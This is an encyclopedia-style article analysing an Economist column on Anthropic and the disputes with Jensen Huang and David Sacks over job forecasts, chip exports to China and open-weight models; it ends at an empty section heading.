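# The Economist's column "The dark horse of AI labs": the attacks on Anthropic and its commercial rise

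## What the column says

"The dark horse of AI labs" is a one-page column about the artificial intelligence (AI) company Anthropic. The Economist printed it on page 63 of its 26 July 2025 issue under Schumpeter, the magazine's regular business column, which is named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter and has no byline. The column tries to explain why a company that puts safety first has drawn attacks from some very powerful people in American technology, and how it still manages to sell so much.

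The Economist (July 2025) attributes the attacks on Anthropic to a mixture of temperament and politics. Do-gooders invite mockery in Silicon Valley. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that many people will lose their jobs to AI, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has publicly told him he is wrong. Amodei also believes Washington has turned against safety. The column is more definite about the business. It describes Anthropic as becoming a powerhouse in sales to other companies, with a pace of sales that grew about tenfold in 2024 and more than fourfold again by July 2025. The line under the headline says the company's "missionary zeal" has helped.

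### Anthropic and how it began

Anthropic develops large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. It sells them under the name Claude, which is also the name of its chatbot. Amodei has led the company from the start, with his sister Daniela as president. According to a profile in the newsletter Big Technology (2025), he went to Princeton to study theoretical physics, switched to biology after his father died of a rare illness in 2006, and turned to machine learning because the biology looked too complicated for human researchers to work out unaided. After working at the Chinese search company Baidu and at Google, he joined OpenAI, the lab that later made ChatGPT, in 2016. There he led the work on GPT-3, a language model released in 2020 that surprised outside researchers with its ability to code, summarise and translate.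 He had more than half of OpenAI's computing power for the work.

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, by then its vice-president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues. In the announcement, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wished the group well, Amodei thanked Altman, and both spoke of working towards safe AI. OpenAI understood that the new project would probably involve less product development and more research. The following May, Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, $124 million from a group led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Amodei expected to concentrate on research for the time being. When it announced its next round, of $580 million, Anthropic said it was founded at the beginning of 2021.

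The people involved in the founders' departure from OpenAI describe a quarrel about trust at least as much as one about technical risk, though the usual short account mentions only safety. Amodei led the building of OpenAI's models, but according to Big Technology he did not control decisions about model releases, deployment, personnel or the company's public image. His group disagreed with the leadership about all of these. Jack Clark, who left with him, recalled spending half his time trying to convince colleagues and the other half working. Amodei told the newsletter that a company's leaders have to be sincere and honest, and that anyone who works for leaders who are not is "just contributing to something bad". In a later Bloomberg interview, which Business Today (2026) reported, he said he saw no point in arguing with people when they shared neither a vision nor trust.

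Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for a September 2026 article in The Atlantic, traces the distrust back to 2017. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese summary of his findings by 龙, gives the main episodes. OpenAI needed money because Elon Musk, its chief backer, was pulling out. Two of its leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, thought up a "Countries Plan", under which OpenAI would auction the rights to its future human-level AI among governments. That December, Amodei wrote to them that the plan would feed an arms race and damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling such technology to any country. Later, during the private trial of GPT-3, Amodei asked Altman for the list of approved customers, and afterwards said he had found a longer list that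 Altman never mentioned. He also disliked OpenAI's turn towards commerce, which he thought broke its early promise to work free of any need for financial returns.

Much of this comes from people with a stake in the matter, including Amodei, who now competes with OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson told Big Technology that the company's decisions on partnerships, releases and funding had since become standard across the industry, including at Anthropic. There is some truth in that claim. Amodei's group left OpenAI, whose commercial turn he disliked, and set up what they described as a research company. In Anthropic's second year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Amodei decided that Anthropic would sell its models to businesses. Anthropic released the Claude chatbot in July 2023 and began to grow quickly, though it had meant to stay below 150 employees.

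### The date of the text

The date matters more than for most columns because the figures were out of date within months. The column appeared in the print issue of 26 July 2025, a day after a reprint in Singapore, The Straits Times' *The Dark Horse of AI Labs* (2025). Its contents fit both dates. The columnist interviewed Amodei on the eve of the release of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's programme for AI, which the White House published on 23 July. The column also refers to a memo by Amodei that had leaked to the magazine Wired that same week. Some listings and copies give incorrect later dates, from October 2025 to April 2026.

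### The argument in order

The column begins by suggesting that Anthropic was perhaps bound to attract some mockery, because it has an in-house philosopher and a chatbot with a French-sounding name, and it puts its safety mission above making money.

The rest of the column depends on its remark about money. Anthropic's prospectus, the document that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, gives some evidence on the point. In this *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must by law pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic's directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit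 of humanity. This is weaker than a duty to put safety first, because the directors must weigh investors' returns and the duty doesn't require them to put those returns last. Other parts of the company's structure do favour the mission. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board, and the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Even so, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei admitted on a podcast that the company struggles to reconcile safety with commercial pressure.

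From mockery the columnist turns to two critics whose standing makes their attacks "striking". Huang is one, with his retort that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. The other is David Sacks, a venture capitalist and one of President Trump's closest advisers on technology, who with his podcast co-hosts had accused Anthropic of being part of a "doomer industrial complex". (A doomer, in this dismissive usage, is someone who warns of grave harm from AI.)

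In the column, Amodei then briskly dismisses the criticisms and laments that the political climate has changed. But that summer he also told Big Technology that the word "doomer" makes him really angry, because within four years of his father's death a new treatment had turned an illness that killed half of its patients into one that doctors could cure 95% of the time. He argued that, given this history, he does not need lessons in the benefits of faster science.

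The column then says that Anthropic is thriving, however lonely Amodei may be in Washington. It repeats his figures for "annualised recurring revenue", which was $1 billion at the end of 2024, "substantially beyond" $4 billion by July 2025, and possibly on course for another tenfold rise over the year. This measure, which most people in the industry call the run rate, is a recent month's recurring sales multiplied by twelve. A run rate of $4 billion therefore means that Anthropic had recently been selling about $333 million worth of its product a month, not that it had earned $4 billion in any year.

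For a company growing this fast, the difference is large. If a run rate climbs at a steady percentage from $100 million in January to $1 billion in December, revenue over those twelve months is only about $390 million, because the run rate was much lower for most of the year. Quartz (2026) gives a later example: Anthropic disclosed a run rate of $47 billion in May 2026, after taking in $10 billion in all of 2025. This gap doesn't make the run rate dishonest, but the figure measures a company's current pace and gives an investor little evidence of whether that pace will last. Amodei's "on pace" is consistent with the arithmetic, since steady tenfold growth from $1 billion in January would have brought the run rate to about $3.6 billion by the time of the interview, and he was claiming more than that.

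The growth came from business-to-business (B2B) sales, meaning sales to companies rather than to individual consumers. Amodei told Big Technology that business customers give Anthropic a better reason to keep improving its models. Raising a model's biochemistry from undergraduate to graduate level might not interest the ordinary chatbot user, he said, but it would be worth something to the drug company Pfizer.

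Most of the revenue comes through an API, or application programming interface, which lets a customer's own software call the model. The customer pays by use. A travel agency, for example, might build a booking assistant for its website. Each time a traveller types a question, the agency's software sends the text to Claude and shows the reply, and Anthropic adds a small charge to the agency's bill. The revenue is therefore a little less secure than the word "recurring" suggests, since the customer can send fewer questions next month or send them to a competitor's model.

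The columnist argues that safety is part of the reason Anthropic is doing well, because business customers want AI they can rely on and a reputation for caution helps to win them. This is the most interesting claim in the column, since it would mean that the caution Anthropic is mocked for also helps it make money. Other business journalists have since taken up the idea, including in Fortune's December 2025 profile, *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*.

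The column's tone then darkens somewhat, because growth has not made Anthropic self-supporting. It was still unprofitable in mid-2025, Big Technology reports, though Amodei had by then raised nearly $20 billion, including $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google. The share of the company he must give up for each new sum depends on its valuation, the price of the whole company implied by what investors pay for a part. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which later collapsed, made an early investment of a reported $500 million of FTX's money for a 13.56% stake, which valued Anthropic at about $3.7 billion. By the summer of 2025 the valuation was $61 billion, and the same $500 million would have bought less than 1%.

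The column turns to Anthropic's search for capital in the Gulf states and the leaked memo in which Amodei explained to his staff why the company would seek money there despite his misgivings. It ends with an Anthropic investor's prediction that the full value of the company's emphasis on safety is yet to be seen.

### Reasons given for the hostility, and reasons left to the reader

The column gives fewer reasons for the attacks than its opening suggests. It says snark at do-gooders is "perhaps" inevitable, but that is a comment on Silicon Valley's manners and explains little about Huang or Sacks. The columnist seems to know this, since the sentence introducing the two men begins "Even so".

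The column explains Huang's retort mostly through the order of events. Amodei warned of job losses, and Huang answered. The column also mentions the dispute over chips. Amodei favours export controls, meaning government limits on selling a technology to foreigners, to keep advanced chips from China, and Nvidia sells those chips. These facts make it reasonable to suspect a commercial motive behind the retort, but that is an inference.

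The change in the political climate is also a stated reason, but the wording is Amodei's, and saying that the winds have shifted "against safety" describes the change from Anthropic's side. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025), writing in the same week, described it differently. In his account, the Biden administration had set out to control a long list of vague and speculative harms, was hostile to open-source software and start-ups, and so in effect handed AI to the largest technology companies. Trump had hired advisers from start-ups and venture capital firms, who planned fewer restrictions and faster adoption. Evans clearly has his own sympathies, but his account shows that many people who welcomed the new policy saw themselves as opposing control by Washington and big companies rather than opposing safety.

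The columnist gives no reason for Sacks's attack on Anthropic, only what he called the company and that he is close to the president. The column leaves out the most obvious explanation, the fight over state AI laws. Earlier in 2025 Congress had considered a moratorium that would have stopped US states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and Amodei had attacked it in a New York Times article. Big Technology's profile, published at almost the same time as the column, lists that article in its opening lines, with the job warnings and the export controls, among the things that had set Amodei at odds with industry and government.

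Because the column omits the moratorium, the attack from Trump's adviser looks like more of the snark from the first paragraph, from a more prominent source, and the column suggests that Anthropic's critics dislike its earnestness. Some of them probably do. But by July 2025 Amodei was also opposing his critics over the moratorium and over which chips Nvidia could sell and to whom. Those disputes would make enemies even for a company without Anthropic's earnestness.

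### Where the information comes from

The column's main source is an interview with Amodei, who gave the run rate, the comparison with the rest of "the history of capitalism" and the complaint about the political winds. The market data on Anthropic's position among sellers of AI to companies are Anthropic's own. The leaked memo comes from press reports. The closing prediction comes from a part-owner of Anthropic, who gains financially if others believe it.

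This dependence did limited harm to the column's account of sales. Anthropic had published no audited accounts in 2025, so every journalist had to rely on what the company disclosed, and the columnist kept Amodei's hedges, including his wish not to be held to the tenfold forecast. The run rates in Big Technology are consistent with his: $1.4 billion in March, $3 billion in May and nearly $4.5 billion in July. The match is weaker confirmation than it appears, because such figures originate with the company, whoever publishes them.

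The one-sidedness is more serious in the column's treatment of the critics. It reports no interview with Huang or Sacks. Instead, it presents a remark each man made elsewhere and then lets Amodei reply. A single page leaves little room, and both men may have been unwilling to talk, but a fuller answer was available. When Big Technology put Amodei's views to Nvidia, a spokesperson accused him of lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source". Regulatory capture is when a company shapes rules for its own benefit, for instance to burden smaller rivals. Nvidia was alleging that Anthropic's talk of safety is a way of competing, a charge unrelated to jobs or an excess of virtue.

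## Jensen Huang's dispute with Amodei over jobs and chips

Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says when he was asked about Amodei's forecast of job losses from AI. Two weeks earlier, the news site Axios had published an interview in which Amodei warned that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment up to 10-20% within one to five years. The quoted words are a paraphrase in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), but Anthropic later confirmed that Amodei stands by his warnings about entry-level work.

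The forecast is narrower than many retellings of it. It covers half of junior office jobs in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting, not half of all jobs, and its window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Amodei said this "could" happen and gave no probability. Axios described how he and others feared the losses would come. AI companies would sell agents, programs that carry out whole tasks on their own, and employers would first stop opening new posts, then stop replacing people who leave, and only then replace existing staff with software. As a partial remedy, Amodei suggested a "token tax" that would give the government perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn whenever someone uses a model. He pointed out that this was against his own economic interest.

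The forecast irritated the White House, and Sacks used it against Anthropic, but Huang's reply is the best known. He gave it on 11 June 2025 at a press briefing at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. A reporter had asked him about employment, and he answered mostly with an accusation about competition. According to Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, Huang attributed three beliefs to Amodei: that AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it, that it is so expensive that nobody else should, and that it is so powerful that it will put everybody out of work, which Huang presented as another reason for Anthropic to be the only builder.

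Huang then argued that developing AI safely means developing it openly, because outsiders can inspect the work: "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe." He also said that AI would change everybody's job and make some obsolete, but would create many too, since "whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people".

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic can build safe and powerful AI, and that he had called for a national transparency standard that would bind Anthropic along with everyone else. A few weeks later, Amodei told Big Technology that Huang's claim was "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" and a bad-faith distortion. He said he had always wanted a race to the top, in which competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices.

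Judging by what Amodei has said, he has the better of this exchange. Huang cited no statement of Amodei's to support the charge, and "everyone will lose their jobs" goes far beyond the half of entry-level office jobs that Amodei has talked about. It is harder to dismiss the more modest accusation that the rules Amodei favours would leave few companies able to compete, whatever he intends. Nvidia's spokesperson meant roughly this by regulatory capture. Whether the accusation is fair depends on the details of each rule, and above all on whether small developers are exempt.

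### The jobs forecast so far

US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, a level the Federal Reserve associates with full employment, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*. There were roughly as many job openings as unemployed people, and the unemployment rate was well below Amodei's range. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so 10% unemployment would mean roughly 17 million out of work, about 10 million more than in June.

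In May 2025 Axios cited layoffs as early signs of the change. Microsoft was cutting 6,000 jobs, Walmart 1,500 and the security company CrowdStrike 500, a total of 8,000, or less than a thousandth of those 10 million. CrowdStrike did name AI as a reason. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects a milder change than Amodei does, projecting slower growth through 2034 in occupations such as technical writing, data entry and customer support.

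Layoffs are a weak test of the forecast. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since that sounds better than admitting to weak sales, and another may replace people with software without saying so. More importantly, the process Axios described is supposed to begin with a fall in hiring, which layoff figures don't capture.

Better evidence comes from Anthropic itself. In July 2026 its head of economics, Peter McCrory, published a summary of 18 months of the company's research, which Lichtenberg set against Amodei's warnings. McCrory compared unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with unemployment among those whose jobs contain few. This is a more sensitive test than the national rate, because a boom or a recession would affect both groups. If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, unemployment should have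 risen more in the first group, but McCrory found no sign of that. He attributes this to the "stubbornly jagged" abilities of AI models. He says there is no occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue in which Claude handles every task, and that people still have to direct the work and catch the errors. He did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by the summer of 2027.

McCrory did find that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs had softened over the previous year. This fits the forecast and is in line with Stanford research that treats such workers as "canaries in the coal mine". His main comparison could easily miss this group, because official statistics sort the unemployed by their last job, and a graduate who has never had one doesn't count towards any occupation's unemployment rate. Softer hiring is still far from the loss of half the jobs, and it can have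 other causes, such as high interest rates or earlier over-hiring. But it is the right kind of evidence for this age group, and it deserves more weight than a list of layoffs.

McCrory's position makes his findings more credible in one respect, because few employees gain by publicly contradicting their chief executive. But a company preparing to sell its shares might welcome less alarm about jobs.

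The fastest version of the forecast, with unemployment of at least 10% after a year, has failed. The slower versions, which run as late as May 2030, remain open. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, which does not rule out 10% in 2030, since the rate went from 5% to 10% in less than two years around the financial crisis of 2008. But the whole rise would have to happen in less than four years. The absence of any effect on experienced workers also counts against the forecast, especially because AI models improved a great deal over the same period. Part of the forecast may never be settled, because no official series counts "entry-level white-collar jobs" and a claim that something "could" happen is not strictly wrong if it doesn't.

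Amodei himself has wavered on whether AI will replace workers. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". By May he was citing the Jevons paradox, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) report from an event in New York, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in the 19th century that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Amodei applied this to work, arguing that if AI does 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10% and get about ten times as much done.

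This is close to Huang's argument that productive companies hire more people, and whether it holds depends on demand. Suppose AI lets a lawyer do ten times as much work and legal fees fall to a tenth. Firms will need twice as many lawyers if clients then buy twenty times as much legal work, but fewer than a third as many if clients buy only three times as much. Huang's claim can also be true of a company but false of its industry, because a productive firm may be hiring to serve customers it took from rivals that are cutting staff.

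Amodei, unlike Huang, cautioned that economies need time to adjust while workers retrain and new demand appears, and he thinks AI is moving faster than any earlier technology. Lichtenberg suggested that Amodei had softened his tone either because he had changed his mind or because pessimism had become a political liability. The second explanation became less convincing the next month, when Amodei was arguing that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income. Huang's position did not change, and in June 2026 he dismissed the idea of AI wiping out half of jobs as "ridiculous", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026).

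For now, the evidence favours Huang on the overall labour market but gives Amodei some support on young workers. Neither man has offered much evidence about jobs in 2030.

### Which chips Nvidia may sell to China

The chip quarrel came before the argument over jobs, although the column introduces Huang through jobs and mentions chips only near its end. By 2 May 2025, almost four weeks before the Axios interview, Anthropic had called for tighter export controls and claimed that smugglers were carrying chips into China in prosthetic baby bumps. Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*). Thubron, in *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning*, adds that another smuggler had packed chips with live lobsters, and that Chinese customs had documented both cases. So Huang already had a commercial grievance against Amodei when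 he arrived in Paris. Big Technology's profile describes Huang's remark about "only they should do it" as a response to Amodei's call for export controls, and doesn't connect it with jobs.

Under the export controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of items that need a licence to leave the country. Since October 2022 the list has included the powerful processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The rules define these processors largely by performance, so a chip above a certain level of computing power needs a licence if the buyer is in China, and the bureau can refuse to grant one. The rules also cover some chips made abroad with American technology, which matters because Nvidia designs its chips in California and has them made in Taiwan.

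Nvidia responded to performance-based limits on chip sales to China by designing a chip that fell just below them, the H20. RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* describes it as a version for China that complied with the earlier rules, while the stronger H100 and H200 stayed off limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration extended the licence requirement to the H20, which in effect stopped the sales. Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Within days Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences and that it hoped to start deliveries soon.

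China provided 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so Huang had a clear commercial interest. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, wrote that Nvidia had gone from the chief target of American technology controls to their "chief influencer". Amodei told The Economist that month that relaxing the controls was "an enormous geopolitical mistake".

Amodei set out his reasons most fully a year later, in a post that Anthropic published in July 2026. His argument starts from the scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably when trained with more computing power. He argues that China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so without American ones it can't build models more powerful than America's. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will get ahead in AI and use its lead to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people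 more deeply than was ever possible. If all of this is right, chips are the one ingredient that Washington can withhold, and selling them to China gives up America's advantage.

The weakest step concerns China's dependence, and Amodei has some evidence for it. In remarks reported by The American Bazaar, he pointed out that the heads of Chinese AI companies themselves blame the chip embargo for holding them back.

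Nvidia's counter-argument is better than its critics usually allow. A ban redirects Chinese demand for AI chips to Chinese chipmakers, who gain captive customers, revenue for research, and the large-scale practical experience that their products lack. Developers also write their software around particular chips, and moving it is slow and expensive, so an engineer who learns on Nvidia's products tends to stay with them. On this view, each year of the ban delays China's AI companies somewhat but also helps build a rival to Nvidia that could later sell to the rest of the world on terms Washington doesn't control. By this reasoning, it is better to keep China dependent on a supplier that has to obey American law. The Brussels Report, a commentary site sympathetic to this position, credits Nvidia with predicting that China would develop its own alternatives if the ban stayed.

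Events in the winter of 2025-26 gave this argument some unexpected support. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far better chip than the H20, in return for a 25% cut for the US government (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision*, 2026). In January, The American Bazaar reported, Chinese officials told customs agents not to let the H200 in. If Beijing wants to keep Nvidia's chips out so that its own chipmakers can grow, an American ban helps it do so. But the same episode suggests that selling chips to China would not keep it dependent for long. Rhodium had already objected in 2025 that the hope of keeping China dependent was at odds with the country's determination to free itself from American technology.

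This disagreement depends more on how soon AI becomes decisive than on either man's view of China. Amodei thinks extremely powerful systems are a few years away. If so, a temporary shortage of chips in China may determine who builds them, and the shortage is worth causing even if it leads to a strong Chinese chip industry in 2035. According to Olson (2026), in *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic*, Huang calls AI a "tool". If that tool spreads through the economy over decades, the main concern is whose products the world builds on, and delaying China by a few years achieves little. The same difference explains much of the argument about jobs, where Amodei's worry is also about speed.

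Later evidence undercuts Nvidia's joke about tall tales. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, more than a large nuclear reactor produces, have ended up in China. Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Much of that gap doesn't indicate smuggling, because China records where a server was made, Taiwan records where it was first shipped, and ordinary servers are legal to sell. Prices are stronger evidence. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and the only servers the analysts know of that cost so much contain AI chips. They put the trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026.

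Large numbers of chips have leaked past the export controls, which suggests that the controls have restrained China less than their supporters hoped. That somewhat supports Huang's argument. But it also means that nobody has seen what well-enforced controls would do, and Amodei has always asked for enforcement as well as rules.

Washington has recently moved towards Amodei's position. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses Chinese companies that rent chips over the internet, for example in a Malaysian data centre, instead of importing them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand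 and Brazil also need a licence.

The rule came while Huang was out of Nvidia. He had resigned on 12 November over reports about his private life that had raised national security concerns, and the board reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump publicly called for it. Trump praised him and said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct, but wanted Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into whether it had complied with export controls (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

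### Nvidia becomes an investor

Five months after the VivaTech briefing, Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic. eWeek's *Davos 2026* describes a November 2025 plan for Nvidia and Microsoft to invest up to $15 billion between them. *Anthropic CEO slams US and Nvidia over AI chip sales to China* (Gülen, 2026) reports that Nvidia's share was $10 billion, as part of a partnership to optimise Claude. Although Huang had accused Anthropic of wanting AI to itself, the large investment makes commercial sense. Anthropic needs enormous amounts of computing power, and Nvidia gains from its growth both as a part-owner and as a supplier.

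The investment did not stop Amodei from criticizing the chip sales. Asked about the H200 sales at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said "I think this is crazy" and compared them to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The comparison is a poor one, since a chip has thousands of harmless uses and a nuclear weapon has none. But Amodei does not seem to have been anxious to please a new investor.

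The two men clashed again in July 2026 over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had released one, Kimi K3, that nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. On 24 July, 25 companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that Huang used his first post on X to promote the letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* credits Huang with leading the effort, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft shepherded it.

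Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of the first 25 companies sold access to a closed frontier model, meaning a leading model that its maker keeps on its own computers. Those companies gave up nothing by signing, but Google and OpenAI, which do sell such models, also signed over the following weekend. Anthropic became the only frontier lab to decline. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

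In the letter, whose full text appears in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories argued that open models let start-ups, hospitals and universities use AI without paying frontier prices, and keep customers from becoming locked into one supplier. On safety, they developed what Huang had said in Paris. They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while many people can examine an open model and repair its faults, and that defenders against cyberattacks need tools as good as the attackers'. They conceded that the original developer loses control of a model once it is public, and that modified copies are difficult to trace.

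Amodei replied on 27 July, in the same post as his argument about chips. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about his main fear, because the most dangerous Chinese model might be one that its makers train in secret and give only to the army. He accepted much of the economic case, but not the claims that open models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he wrote that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing a defence takes years.

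On this point Amodei's position seems sounder. When many people look for bugs in open-source software, maintainers can fix what they find for everyone who installs the update. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, so anyone who wants the dangerous version can keep it. The signatories may be right about cyber defence, where software companies can issue fixes in days, but that wouldn't make them right about viruses. Amodei asked for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested before release, with the results deciding whether it is released. He also spoke well of proposals to exempt weaker models made by start-ups and universities. That partly answers the complaint about regulatory capture, but a start-up trying to catch up with Anthropic would lose its exemption just as it became a competitive threat.

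### How far interest explains each position

Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, finds commercial motives on both sides of the argument over open models. Nvidia sells more chips if many companies can compete with Anthropic, while Amodei has to persuade customers that Claude is worth a much higher price than the alternatives.

Almost everything Huang has said in this dispute would sell more chips if people acted on it, including his optimism about jobs and his support for open models and sales to China. At a San Francisco conference in September 2026, where Amodei called for slower development, Huang's advice was to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He may still be sincere, since someone who had believed for decades that more computing power is good for the world might well have founded Nvidia. But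 his public positions give hardly any evidence of whether he is motivated by conviction or commercial interest, because the two have never conflicted.

Huang makes the same complaint about Amodei. *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that in September Huang suggested the alarm over AI and cyberattacks doubles as a sales pitch. The complaint has some merit. Telling employers that a product may soon do the work of half their junior staff advertises it, and Amodei gave Axios his forecast after a day on stage promoting Claude 4. Chip controls hold back the Chinese companies whose cheap models threaten Anthropic's prices, as would Amodei's proposed crackdown on large-scale distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

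Yet Amodei has also taken positions against his own interests. A token tax would fall on Anthropic's revenue, and in Davos he attacked a policy that benefits one of his largest investors. He also refused to sign the open-weights letter, although Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed it, and all four have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic or pledged to. Since he already opposed a ban, he could have signed with a note of reservation and lost very little. OpenAI and Google had the same commercial reasons as Anthropic to dislike open models, and they signed. Interest alone therefore can't explain his refusal, though stubbornness might explain it as well as principle does.

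At a White House lunch on 29 September 2026, Huang and others questioned Amodei about his warnings, and he answered that it was important to be honest (Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*). Such honesty may become harder now that Anthropic has outside shareholders. The company sold shares to the public in November, and Olson noted that they fell on the news of Huang's reinstatement while other technology stocks rose. She suggested that Anthropic's founders might have to soften their approach to Washington because of their duty to these shareholders.

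## David Sacks's charges against Anthropic

David Sacks helped write the AI policy that Jensen Huang had to lobby for. Sacks was an early executive at the payments company PayPal and co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. He also hosts All-In, a podcast about technology, business and politics, with fellow investors Jason Calacanis, Chamath Palihapitiya and David Friedberg. In December 2024 Trump chose him to advise the White House on AI and cryptocurrency, a job most people call "AI czar".

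Gizmodo pointed out in October 2025 that Sacks did the job as a special government employee. People with that status can work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private business. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, still called him the AI czar in March 2026, but by early June Fortune was calling him the former AI czar.

### The All-In episode of May 2025

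The column mentions "a recent podcast" without a date. The best match is *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, an All-In Podcast episode released on 31 May 2025, within days of Amodei's jobs forecast. Its first 25 minutes are about what the programme notes call the "AI doomer ecosystem", with Anthropic at the centre. Nobody in those 25 minutes uses the column's phrase, "doomer industrial complex". Calacanis comes closest, when he shows the others an article about an "AI existential risk industrial complex". Sacks was using the column's version by November 2025, as Roytburg reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). The columnist may have shortened the article's phrase or had another episode in mind.

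The four hosts also didn't make the same accusation. Palihapitiya, who thought Claude was a great product, talked about money. Friedberg made the general point that people use fear to gain power whenever society changes quickly. Sacks was interested in politics. He said he wasn't bashing any particular product or company, though he had just named Anthropic as one of three "key nodes" in a network.

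Palihapitiya, rather than Sacks, claimed that Anthropic's safety warnings tend to coincide with "key fundraising moments". He argued that Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their profits, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have to attract investors and therefore need "an angle". As evidence, he suggested asking a language model, which he said would find the claim fairly accurate. When he asked whether people at Anthropic believe in the danger only while raising money, Sacks replied that they always believe in it but might time their press releases.

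Nobody on the podcast gave dates, and the dates are weak evidence for the charge. Anthropic had raised money in March 2025, and by late July the press was speculating about another round. The jobs forecast came about halfway between the two. If a company raises money once or twice a year, almost everything it says will come within a few months of a funding round. To support the charge, Palihapitiya would have had to show that Anthropic's warnings come closer to its funding rounds than its other announcements do.

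Sacks also complained that Anthropic keeps picking the most sensational version of a legitimate worry, and gave bioweapons, superintelligence and job losses as examples. He said the bioweapons scare helped bring about the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and rested on an example of Claude's output that turned out to be untrue. He didn't say who had discredited it. He misquoted Amodei's jobs forecast as the loss of half of all white-collar jobs within two years, when Amodei had said half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. Sacks's objection that nobody can know such a number still has some force against the correct forecast.

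### The donors

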